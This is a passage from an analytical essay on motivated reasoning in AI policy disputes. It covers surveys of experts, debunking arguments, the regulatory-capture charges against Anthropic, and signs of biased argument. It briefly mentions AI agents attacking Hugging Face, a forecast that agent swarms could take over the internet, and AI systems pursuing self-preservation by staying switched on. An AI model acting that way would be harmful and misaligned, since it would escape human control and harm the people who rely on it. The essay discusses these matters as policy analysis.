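Bao also grouped the scientists by the risks and benefits they expected from AI, and compared the groups' views on regulation. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, expected both high risks and high benefits. Sceptics, who expected high risks and low benefits, were more liberal than any other group. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 1.87 to the claim that existing rules for AI applications are sufficient, while supporters, who expected low risks and high benefits, gave it 2.60. As expected, the more liberal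 group was less satisfied with the rules, but both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so even supporters leaned towards thinking the rules were inadequate.

The sizes of these groups depend on how researchers define them. Bao counted 21% of the scientists as sceptics, but O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Bao and two co-authors that puts the figure at 9.5%. The link between politics and perceived risk does not depend on the groups, because Bao also measured it directly across the whole sample.

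### Values and AI among the public

Studies of the public look more closely at moral and cultural outlook. Matthew O'Shaughnessy, Daniel Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They measured four values: individualism (the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society), egalitarianism (the wish for more equality between social groups), general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. All four helped to predict people's attitudes to AI in areas such as policing, medicine and weapons.

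People who expected more benefits from AI were more willing to see it used, but their expectations did not predict their views on how to govern it. If the same holds for experts, the benefits an expert expects from AI will not predict which rules she supports.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students who had just completed an AI course in an online master's programme. They call these students experts. Nearly all had worked in computing or another technical field, but most were not AI researchers. The students were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it.

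The statistical model behind these findings assumes that cultural values affect attitudes to AI and not the other way round, so the results cannot confirm this. The assumption is reasonable for members of the public in 2021, most of whom had probably thought little about AI. It would be less safe for experts, because a researcher who has spent ten years worrying that companies will build something uncontrollable may become less individualist as a result.

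In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (2025), Sebastian Hemesath and Markus Tepe tested more directly whether attitudes distort how people read evidence. In two experiments, they gave German citizens statistics on how well an AI system allocated parking permits, drove cars or predicted whether prisoners would reoffend. If people engage in motivated reasoning, they should read the statistics correctly more often when they like the correct answer.

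People's general attitudes to AI had this effect in all three areas, but their preferences about regulating AI had it only in some. Attitudes to a technology may therefore bias people more reliably than opinions about how to regulate it. However, Hemesath and Tepe could not assign those attitudes at random, so the experiments do not fully separate motivated reasoning from confirmation bias.

The results also cannot be applied directly to experts, who have more practice with statistics but often more at stake. Americans may be less politically divided over AI than over other sciences, at least so far. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which uses surveys of American adults from 2023 to 2025, describes views of AI scientists as less politicised than views of climate scientists or scientists in general.

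### Four explanations of the same correlation

A commitment is most likely to have influenced an expert's policy views if it clearly came first, so Bao's results on politics are the best evidence of such influence among the surveys of experts. Most people probably form a political outlook before they study AI, and few become conservative because they think AI is safe. The experiments with debaters and forensic experts show that a role can change professional judgements, so it would not be surprising if political loyalty did too. But differences in trust or experience could produce the same pattern without motivated reasoning. The UCL survey found only small differences between universities and companies, which is evidence against a large effect of working in industry as such.

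Career choice is a natural explanation for the views of Field's safety researchers, since people who think AI can always be turned off have little reason to join a safety fellowship. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young researchers are worried about catastrophe. If 20% of the worried ones and 1% of the others take safety jobs, the field gains 60 worried people and 7 unworried ones. If safety organisations instead recruit 67 of the 1,000 at random, about 20 are worried when they arrive, and the job might then persuade another 40. A survey would find 60 worried people out of 67 in both cases, although nobody changed their mind in the first and most people did in the second. Surveys of open-weight developers or of scholars who study algorithmic bias would have the same problem.

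Field himself prefers an explanation based on the experts' training, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research. Many experts did not know its basic ideas. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew such ideas also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

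Some of that gap may come from including the seven safety researchers, who need these terms for their work. Their average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed that AIs can always be turned off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. The remaining gap fits Field's explanation, but it could also arise because worried people go and read about safety. Sceptics could add that a field's vocabulary carries its assumptions, so people who learn the terms from those who accept the arguments are partly being persuaded.

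Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped decide between these possibilities. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had caused it. Field takes the small changes as support for the idea that participants hold firm worldviews.

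The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. By the formula used earlier for comparing research teams, two groups of that size would reliably reveal only a difference of about

2.8 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.84

standard deviations. Having ratings from before the reading improves on this somewhat, but one short text would rarely have such a large effect on an expert. The result is compatible with stubborn experts and also with experts who update sensibly on a little new information.

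Bao's survey offers little support for training as a common cause, if a scientist's discipline is a fair measure of training. Life scientists expected slightly fewer risks and fewer benefits than computer scientists. Adding discipline and collaboration to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in expected risks or benefits. The model already included politics and attitudes toward science, so this increase excludes any effect they shared with discipline. A scientist's broad discipline is also a poor indicator of what they were taught about AI safety.

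Deference is harder to assess, because it depends on whom people listen to. It would explain why Field's experts held unrelated beliefs together, since people who trust the same sources pick up the same claims. It would also often be reasonable, because a specialist in computer vision cannot check every argument about superintelligence and may do well to follow colleagues who have tried. Bao found that scientists who had worked with people from a wider range of disciplines expected slightly fewer risks, but this does not show whether they had adopted their collaborators' views.

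If deference is common, agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a survey reaches 100 experts in ten research groups of ten, and the correlation between the answers of colleagues in the same group is 0.3. The standard correction for such clusters divides the number of people by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 100 answers then give about as precise an estimate of average opinion as 27 independent ones. The same would be true of a petition from an AI company's staff, a statement by safety researchers or an open letter from developers of open-weight models.

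A single survey cannot distinguish between the four explanations, because it records an expert's beliefs, job and politics at the same moment. Surveying more people would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show what causes it. If researchers surveyed the same people before they chose a job and again several years later, they could at least rule out career choice as the cause of any change in their views that came after the choice. They would still have to separate the effect of a new motive from the effects of new knowledge and new colleagues, because an engineer who joins an AI company acquires all three at once.

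## What an advocate's motive shows about the advocate's claim

Critics in the AI dispute seldom wait for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. They point to a company's share sale or a researcher's donor and treat the matter as settled. But even if a critic could prove that the engineer turned against licensing because of her shares, he would still have to find out whether licensing works.

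### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

When people take an advocate's word for something they cannot check, they are relying on what philosophers call testimony. A motive makes her testimony less valuable, because she might say the same thing even if it were false. If she gives an argument, people can examine its premises and ask whether the conclusion follows. Her motive cannot make a valid argument invalid, because validity depends only on how the premises relate to the conclusion.

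Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes some claims that readers must take on trust and others that they can check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Readers have to take his word for much of this forecast, because he sees unreleased models and they do not. But he also cites an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and outside investigators have published their own account of it. His main argument, which anyone can assess, is that safety research needs time to catch up, and that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from the extra time. Readers who distrust Amodei can reject his forecast, but they still have to address the evidence from the attack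 and his argument about safety research.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

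In politics the fallacy is usually an appeal to motive, in which a critic rejects a claim because the person making it stands to gain. The critic often shows only that a motive could exist and assumes that it had an effect. The accusation is also too easy to make, since it can fit opposing claims. An AI company that warns of danger makes its products sound powerful and invites rules that may burden its rivals, while a company that denies the danger protects its sales. If both statements are self-serving, a reader cannot tell from the companies' interests which one is false.

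An advocate's motive still matters when people check arguments for themselves. An advocate can give a valid argument from true premises and leave out the best evidence on the other side. A listener won't find the omission by checking each step, but if she knows the advocate's motive, she knows where to look for it. Legislators have too little time to check everything, so it makes sense for them to look hardest at the advocates with the most to gain.

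Motives also matter when a law gives someone power. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's framework calls for evaluators to certify their independence and for a system that rates and assigns them, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers have studied a more careful version of the charge, aimed at the person who holds the belief. A debunking argument claims that a belief loses its justification because of how the person came to hold it. Applied to the engineer, it has three premises and a conclusion:

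1. Her shares caused her to believe that licensing is a mistake.
2. Owning shares in an AI company is no guide to whether licensing is a mistake.
3. A person who learns that something of this kind caused her belief should become less confident in it.
4. She should therefore become less confident that licensing is a mistake.

It is hard to establish what caused any one advocate's belief, and a motive can influence a belief to different degrees. If owning shares only made her a little quicker to accept arguments that would have persuaded her anyway, her motive shows very little about her claim.

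An employee's shares in an AI company are no guide to whether her claims about it are true, but the same job may have given her good evidence by letting her watch safety tests from the inside. Similarly, a campaigner may have joined a safety group because she had read good research on deceptive AI systems. Her loyalty to the group now affects what she believes, but she became loyal because of evidence. A critic who attributes either woman's belief to her motives has to separate their effect from the effect of the evidence.

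The third premise is the most disputed. Roger White's *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. As a student at Oxford, Cohen came to accept a sharp distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. He later noticed that students at Harvard tended to reject it, and that he would probably have rejected it too if he had studied there.

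It is not obvious why this is unsettling. One possibility is that capable people at Harvard considered the same arguments and disagreed with him. In that case, the disagreement gives him reason to doubt, and it would do so even if he knew nothing about where anyone's beliefs came from. Another is that he would have believed in the distinction even if it were false. But that standard would rule out too many beliefs, including the belief that we are not in a perfect simulation, which we would hold even if we were in one. White doubted that facts about a belief's causes have any special power to undermine it. If he is right, an AI company employee who learns that equally well-informed academics support licensing has a reason to reconsider, and the fact that the company pays her adds little to that reason.

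Katia Vavova gave debunking arguments more credit in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018). She argued that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is sometimes, but not always, evidence of error. Under her principle, a person should lower her confidence in a belief to the extent that she has good reason, independent of that belief, to think she is mistaken. The principle does not require independent proof that her thinking is reliable. That requirement would undermine nearly every belief, because nobody can check their own thinking without using some of it.

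Suppose the engineer learns only that she would have kept supporting licensing if she had stayed at the university. Either her current view or the one she would have held is wrong, but she has no reason yet to think it is her current one. Now suppose her company chose by lot which staff to pay in shares and which in cash, and those paid in shares became much more hostile to licensing. The lottery gave nobody any information about licensing, so she has good independent reason to think that being paid in shares pushes people towards error.

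She can also estimate how much to correct for the shares. If they doubled the odds that staff gave to licensing being a mistake, and she is 80% confident that it is, she should halve her odds from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers her confidence to 67%. This correction gives her no reason to believe that licensing works.

*How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures, 2015) argues that an influence on belief is especially worrying when it works through a desire for a particular answer, because psychological research on motivated reasoning has shown how such desires bias the way people handle evidence. Most influences on belief do not work this way. A girl who learned from her school atlas that Ottawa is the capital of Canada would have believed something else if the atlas had been wrong, but she had no desire for the answer to be Ottawa.

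This protects many beliefs from debunking, but most political and moral beliefs remain exposed, including beliefs about other people's bias. A critic who has argued for years that AI companies exaggerate the danger would like to find that Amodei is insincere, so he should discount his own suspicion too. If both sides make similar corrections, they will be less certain but will still disagree.

The argument also applies only to people who rely on the suspect belief. Someone who studied licensing for himself and gave the engineer's opinion no weight has nothing to correct when he learns about her shares.

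### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* links the attack to SB 53, the California transparency law, which Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support before it passed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company would have preferred a federal standard and had backed California's law because Congress had not acted. He added that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups.

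Yann LeCun made a similar charge in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that attackers used AI to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human involvement, and Senator Chris Murphy had responded by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his view that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models.

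Both men made a claim about motive alongside claims that do not depend on it. Whether SB 53 hurts start-ups depends on which companies it covers and what it requires of them. LeCun's appeal to motive is easier to justify, because Anthropic held most of the evidence about the attack and outsiders had to take its word. Still, a critic of the study would make a stronger case by showing which of its findings the evidence failed to support.

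Sacks returned to the subject after Amodei's September essay, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson quotes Sacks telling the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". This objection does not depend on a bad motive, because customers can lose even when sincere rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. Felstead (2026) had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Erickson treats Amodei's wish for government involvement as the strongest evidence of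 a capture scheme, but a company that wanted to slow down lawfully would make the same request.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Under the pacing rule, a government agency could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Amodei still opposed a full pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

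The conservative site Hot Air called for deep cynicism about the plan. Its most useful objection is to the compute threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The bill reportedly counts a model as "frontier" if its training took 10²⁵ operations, whereas current frontier models take about 10²⁷. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. A threshold at 1% of the frontier could cover many companies that are far from it, which fits poorly with Amodei's claim that the rules he supports fall entirely or mainly on the leaders.

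Amodei had answered the capture charge on X, in a post archived by The Code. He said that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had objected to a lower limit in an earlier California bill. The form of pacing Anthropic prefers would slow the very best models and let others catch up, which would hurt Anthropic's business and help its challengers. If the draft bill also exempts small companies by revenue, its low compute threshold matters much less. Readers can check the bill's text for such an exemption without forming any view of Amodei's character.

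Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, raises the problem that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait between models, while a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. A revenue exemption would only partly solve this. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner also bases its argument on the effects of Amodei's proposals, "regardless of" his motives.

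Other parts of the proposal are harder to explain as capture. Erickson complained that the September essay left out product liability, which he thought would cost Anthropic more than audits. In November Amodei wrote that AI laws should not weaken existing liability and that obeying them should not shield companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted rules only for its own benefit would have good reason to ask for immunity.

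Anthropic's defenders also reply that its support for regulation predates the money now at stake. Amodei worked on AI risk in 2016, before he co-founded the company, and asked the Senate for regulation in 2023. The 2026 share sale therefore cannot be the original source of his concern, though it could still have influenced which rules he favours and how strict he wants them.

Anthropic's record of support is also uneven. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill of 2024. Anthropic later told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Even a consistent record would not rule out self-interest, because a company that has been among the leaders for years has had the same reason to want barriers to entry throughout.

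### Checking who funded whom

Erickson wrote that Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large investment round, but Anthropic's May 2021 announcement confirms that Jaan Tallinn led it. Erickson also wrote that "the people who own Anthropic" fund the campaign to regulate it, and added that Claude had written almost the whole column. Tallinn and Moskovitz both pay for AI safety work, but they are two investors among many. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that Google and Amazon are also shareholders, and neither company is known for funding campaigns to slow AI down.

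According to Hot Air, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran one of Anthropic's fundraising rounds. Anthropic announced in April 2022 that he had led its second round. In venture capital, "led" means that he was the main investor, not that he worked for the company.

Hot Air also claims that Anthropic and its associates control the organisations that would act as evaluators. One primary document supports part of this. In a 2017 page about its $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. METR, the evaluation group that Amodei suggested for the embedded role, began as a project at a research centre that Christiano founded.

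These people clearly belong to a close circle, but a shared house in 2017 does not show that Anthropic controls METR in 2026. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Sacks's milder claim, that METR is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff, has more support than Hot Air's.

Such ties matter because evaluators ask the public to take their word. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers cannot repeat the analysis, so they have to ask how independent METR is. Under Amodei's November plan, the government could supply its own evaluators as well as license private ones.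 If the agency also assigned evaluators to companies, many of the worries about friends and investors would be much weaker.

### Company delays as costly signals

Amodei's defenders can also point to what Anthropic has done. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller experiments continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

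Economists treat a sacrifice as a signal when it distinguishes people who would otherwise look alike. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can infer ability from a degree only because less able workers find it harder to get one. Likewise, a company's delay is evidence that it cares about safety only if a company that cared solely about profit would have been less likely to delay.

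Anthropic said in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A profit-seeking company might well have done the same, since these are among Anthropic's most valuable assets. Safety also helps sell models. Amodei had told Fortune a year earlier that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

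Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and rose about 7% on the morning it appeared. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. The blog acknowledges that an index provider was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them. More importantly, investors had known about the delay since October, so the price should already have reflected any loss they expected from it. The rise is therefore little evidence of what the delay cost.

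There are signs that the pause cost Anthropic something. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a model could be expensive. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful rivals. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume.

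Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's leaders would accept a real commercial loss for safety and that they take only profitable precautions. If he thinks they would announce such a delay with a probability of 60% on the first view and 30% on the second, his likelihood ratio is 2, and his confidence that they would accept a loss rises from 50% to 67%. Another observer may think better security was so valuable to Anthropic that the probability of a delay was 60% on either view. Her likelihood ratio is 1, so she should not change her mind.

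A longer delay earlier in the year may be better evidence. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A company interested only in profit would be less likely to do this than to spend six weeks on security, unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power, would have delayed the release anyway.

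Anthropic's positions have also harmed it in ways that are difficult to explain as marketing. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools for certain offensive operations. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the company's prospectus lists investigations, selective enforcement and lost government contracts among the possible consequences of its public stances. But these stances also bring some benefit, since Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

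Going public gives Anthropic new reasons to avoid the costs of doing the right thing. Its leaders can now watch their wealth rise and fall every day, and the company will want to sell more shares at a good price. New shareholders cannot simply replace the founders, though, because a special class of share leaves the founders largely in control. Mowshowitz describes this arrangement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and finds that the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is costly.

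Some safety advocates consider the sacrifices far too small. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) says this offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A company that shared these estimates and did only what Anthropic has done would look insincere.

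Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He runs an AI company, so he has a strong reason to want this to be true, and Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it. A costly delay is some evidence that Amodei believes what he writes rather than advocating it strategically. It is hardly any evidence against motivated reasoning, because people who have persuaded themselves of something will also accept losses for it.

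### The accusers' interests

Most of Anthropic's accusers have conflicts of interest of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Citing his financial disclosures, the New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. Rules that burden start-ups could reduce the value of such investments. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and he denied any wrongdoing. LeCun was still at Meta, an open-weight developer, when he accused Anthropic of trying to shut out open models. He was reportedly about to leave, and later founded his own AI company. Like Amodei, he could reply that his views were long-standing, since he had defended open research for many years.

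The Los Angeles Times reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump in a public phone call that there had been too much alarmism about AI. Nvidia sells chips to companies that would need fewer of them if they trained models more slowly. The same article quotes Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, who objects that AI companies want to choose their own evaluators. He now works for an evaluation lab that could gain from independent testing. Lifland's organisation relies on donations, and its reputation depends on its forecasts of rapid, dangerous progress.

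Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* proposes scepticism whenever the head of an established firm asks for more regulation. The same reasoning applies when an investor in start-ups asks for less regulation, a chipmaker calls for calm, or an evaluator recommends evaluation. Applying the rule to everyone removes much of the testimony from the dispute and leaves the claims that people can check, such as what a bill's thresholds cover, how much an audit costs and what happened at Hugging Face.

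### Rules that serve a company and the public

The economist George Stigler gave the capture charge its best-known theoretical basis in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, or help fixing prices. It often succeeds because each firm gains enough from a favourable rule to lobby for it, while each customer loses too little to organise against it.

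AI policy could provide a version of each benefit. A costly licence could keep out new competitors, and restrictions on open-weight models would limit a substitute. An agreement on the pace of progress could work like a cartel, since companies would earn money from each model for longer before a better one replaced it. Stigler's theory applies equally to opponents of regulation. Start-up investors and open-model developers can lobby for a federal law that blocks state rules. The public would share the resulting risks, and it is no better organised than Anthropic's customers.

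The theory predicts what companies will ask for, but not whether the public loses. One of Stigler's own examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks, which competed with the railways. In the early 1930s these limits varied widely. Stigler found that they tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks and where railway journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. Limits also tended to be higher where the roads were better. Private interests influenced the limits, but heavy trucks do damage weak roads.

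In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how the two kinds of reason combine. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money at stake in keeping them. The bootleggers' profits do not show whether the laws reduced drunkenness.

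The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, casting some AI chief executives as the bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI start-ups. The division into two groups fits Anthropic poorly, because the same people may hold both motives. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the companies calling for a slowdown have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' views are genuine but warns against letting them form a "safety cartel".

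The public and the leading companies can both gain from a licence. Suppose a licence prevents harm worth an average of $10 billion a year but keeps out some competitors, so customers pay $4 billion more. Of this, $3 billion is extra profit for the leading companies, which lobbied for the licence, and $1 billion covers the cost of compliance. The public is still $6 billion better off. If a stricter licence prevented the same amount of harm but kept out so many competitors that customers paid $12 billion more, the public would be $2 billion worse off. The companies might have the same motives and make the same speeches in both cases.

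Amodei's pacing plan could therefore help or hurt Anthropic, depending on its details. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026. Amodei argues that if an agency slowed only the leaders, their followers could catch up and undercut their prices. If the agency also slowed companies further back, or if the cost of evaluation kept those companies from reaching the frontier, the leaders could keep their position while spending less on new models. His November essay names five principles, but Congress would have to decide which companies each one binds.

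## Signs of motivated reasoning in arguments about AI policy

An advocate's investments and donors suggest what she might want to believe, but her arguments may be better evidence of whether that wish affected her reasoning. Philosophers, psychologists and bloggers have described patterns that should make a reader suspicious, and five of them are common in disputes about AI. Each also has an innocent explanation, so a pattern counts as evidence only if motivated reasoners show it more often than honest ones. Nobody appears to have measured how often either group shows these patterns when arguing about AI policy. A critic who finds one therefore has a reason to look further, but not enough evidence to conclude that the advocate's reasoning was motivated.

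### Convenient conclusions that travel together

In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about how to do good effectively, warned against "suspicious convergence", in which someone finds that the option they already favoured is also the best by a quite different standard. Suppose an AI executive concludes that voluntary safety frameworks are best for her company's profits, for public safety and for small firms. These standards may broadly agree, but the best model may still differ between them, just as the tallest person in a town is seldom the heaviest even though taller people tend to be heavier. If six governance models were ranked independently on each standard, the chance that the most profitable one also came first on the other two would be 1/6 × 1/6, or about 3%. The real chance is higher, because the standards are related and some models do badly on all of them. A conclusion that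 voluntary frameworks were best for profits and fairly good for safety would be much less suspicious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, made a related point in a 2007 passage that Schubert quotes. He accepts that the evidence on a simple question of fact may all point one way, but sees "no reason for complex actions with many consequences" to look so one-sided. Whether a model can write working malware is a question of fact, while requiring a licence is a complex action that might prevent accidents, delay medicines, protect the leading companies and drive some developers abroad. An advocate who says licensing would reduce danger, cost almost nothing, help start-ups and strengthen national security has probably left something out.

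Some advocates also agree with their allies on every question, even when the questions have little to do with one another. *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, examines this pattern in American politics. Joshi calls two questions orthogonal if a position on one does not commit a person to a position on the other. In a survey of 406 people, views on nine subjects, including immigration, guns and the minimum wage, were so closely correlated that a single left-right factor accounted for 44% of the variation.

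Joshi argues that this should trouble partisans on both sides. If one side is right about nearly all the disputed questions, the other must be wrong about nearly all of them. Someone who guesses gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so ignorance does not explain being wrong that often. Something would have to draw the mistaken side towards false answers on unrelated subjects. The most promising explanation Joshi considers is that conservatives respond more than liberals to values such as loyalty and authority, but a partisan would still have to show which side's values lead to the truth. He concludes that partisans should hold their political beliefs less firmly.

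A short calculation shows how much an advocate claims when she is sure of a whole package of views. Five yes-or-no questions about AI policy allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers. If she is 70% reliable on each question, independently of the others, the probability that she is right on all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

She may be justified in being 70% confident in each answer, but she should think there is an 83% chance that at least one is wrong.

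Brian Hedden replies in *The Rational Partisan* that people can also cluster around the truth. Suppose 1,000 people answer five questions independently, each with a 70% chance of getting any given question right. About 168 of them will get all five right, about 72 will give each of the five combinations with a single mistake, and only two or three will get everything wrong. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the correct combination. An opposing cluster can form if other people copy the answers of one leader, who need not be drawn to falsehood and may only have made some ordinary mistakes.

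Someone who finds herself in one of two such clusters, and can't tell which is right, has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, which is better than 17%. But the existence of the other cluster should also lower her confidence in each answer the two clusters dispute, from 70% to about 50%. Hedden's argument therefore supports partisans less than it first appears to. It also requires a large number of people who think independently, and experts may not meet that condition if they work in a few research groups and defer to one another. Hedden accepts that his model is unrealistic in many ways, and that direct evidence about a policy can justify more confidence than the clusters alone do.

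A person's answers to many questions can also line up for a good reason, because they all depend on one underlying belief. Joshi gives the example of an engineer who overestimates the Moon's gravity and so gets every calculation about a landing wrong. In AI policy, the underlying belief might be about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within two years may reasonably think that a new agency would come too late, that voluntary promises are too weak and that a pause is worth its downsides. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, give a similar role to the belief that people could lose control of AI. They think disagreement about this leads to disputes over urgency, funding, which regulations are proportionate, and even whether people who warn of the danger are sincere.

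The earlier calculation changes if the answers depend on one belief. Suppose an advocate has a 70% chance of being right about when powerful AI will arrive. If she is right, each of her five policy answers has a 95% chance of being correct, and if she is wrong, each has a 12% chance. She is still about 70% reliable on each question. But her chance of being right on all five is now about 54%, because

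0.7 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.54

and her chance of being wrong on all five rises from 0.2% to about 16%. Two opposing camps can therefore form among people who reason honestly and disagree about one hard question. This also answers Joshi's puzzle in such cases, since a single mistake would explain why one camp is wrong about so much.

A critic can test whether an underlying belief links an advocate's answers by asking what she would favour if that belief changed. An advocate who supports a pause because she expects powerful AI in two years should reconsider if she comes to expect it in 2050. If she would keep all five answers, her forecast did not connect them. Some links are also hard to explain by any forecast, such as the correlation in Field's survey between thinking that AGI is too distant to worry about and thinking that people can always switch AI off.

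Hedden also suggests checking how many people differ from the majority on just one answer. There should be many in a cluster of independent thinkers, but none if everyone copies all their answers from a leader. If everyone at an AI company or a campaign group agrees on all five questions, copying is a likely explanation, although the organisation may have hired people who already agreed.

### Stricter standards of proof for unwelcome claims

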